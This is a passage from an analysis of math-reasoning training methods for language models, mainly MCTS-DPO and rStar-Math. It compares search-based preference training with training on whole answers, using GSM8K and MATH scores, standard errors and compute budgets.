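The last column probably understates rStar-Math's improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best settings for each model, and the rStar-Math policy might also have scored higher with such tuning. But the gains on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are still large, so a weak baseline can't explain all of the improvement.

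### Unequal computing

The search's larger computing budget could explain why search traces did better than sampled traces in Guan and colleagues' experiment, though a weak base score can't. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies a related problem at test time, where researchers give the trained model a larger budget than the baseline and credit the whole difference in performance to training.

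MCTS-DPO provides a more balanced comparison because Xie and colleagues also trained the model on preferences between whole answers, with the same kinds of feedback and a comparable computing budget, but without tree search.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 |
| Preferences between whole answers | 79.7 | 32.9 |
| Preferences between steps, from search | 80.7 | 32.2 |
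| The same, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 |

The version without search scored 0.7 points higher than the version with search on MATH and 1.0 point lower on GSM8K. If Xie and colleagues used the full test sets, both differences are smaller than one standard error. Both methods improved on the starting model by more than three standard errors on MATH. Training on preferences therefore seems to have helped, but there is no sign that taking the preferences from a search tree helped more.

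MCTS-DPO's main reported gain of 5.8 points on MATH comes from the version with reference solutions, which raised the accuracy of the training preferences from 81.2% to 97.9%. The 2.5 points it gains over the version without them are evidence that correct worked solutions help, and a method without tree search could also use those solutions.

Xie and colleagues also tried using the extra computing at test time. Sampling many answers from the model and taking the most common one raised its MATH score above 35%, compared with about 32% for a single answer after training with search. On the SciQ science questions, this voting levelled off at about 84%, while the trained model reached 88.6%. Voting also takes more computing for each new question, because the model must generate many answers.
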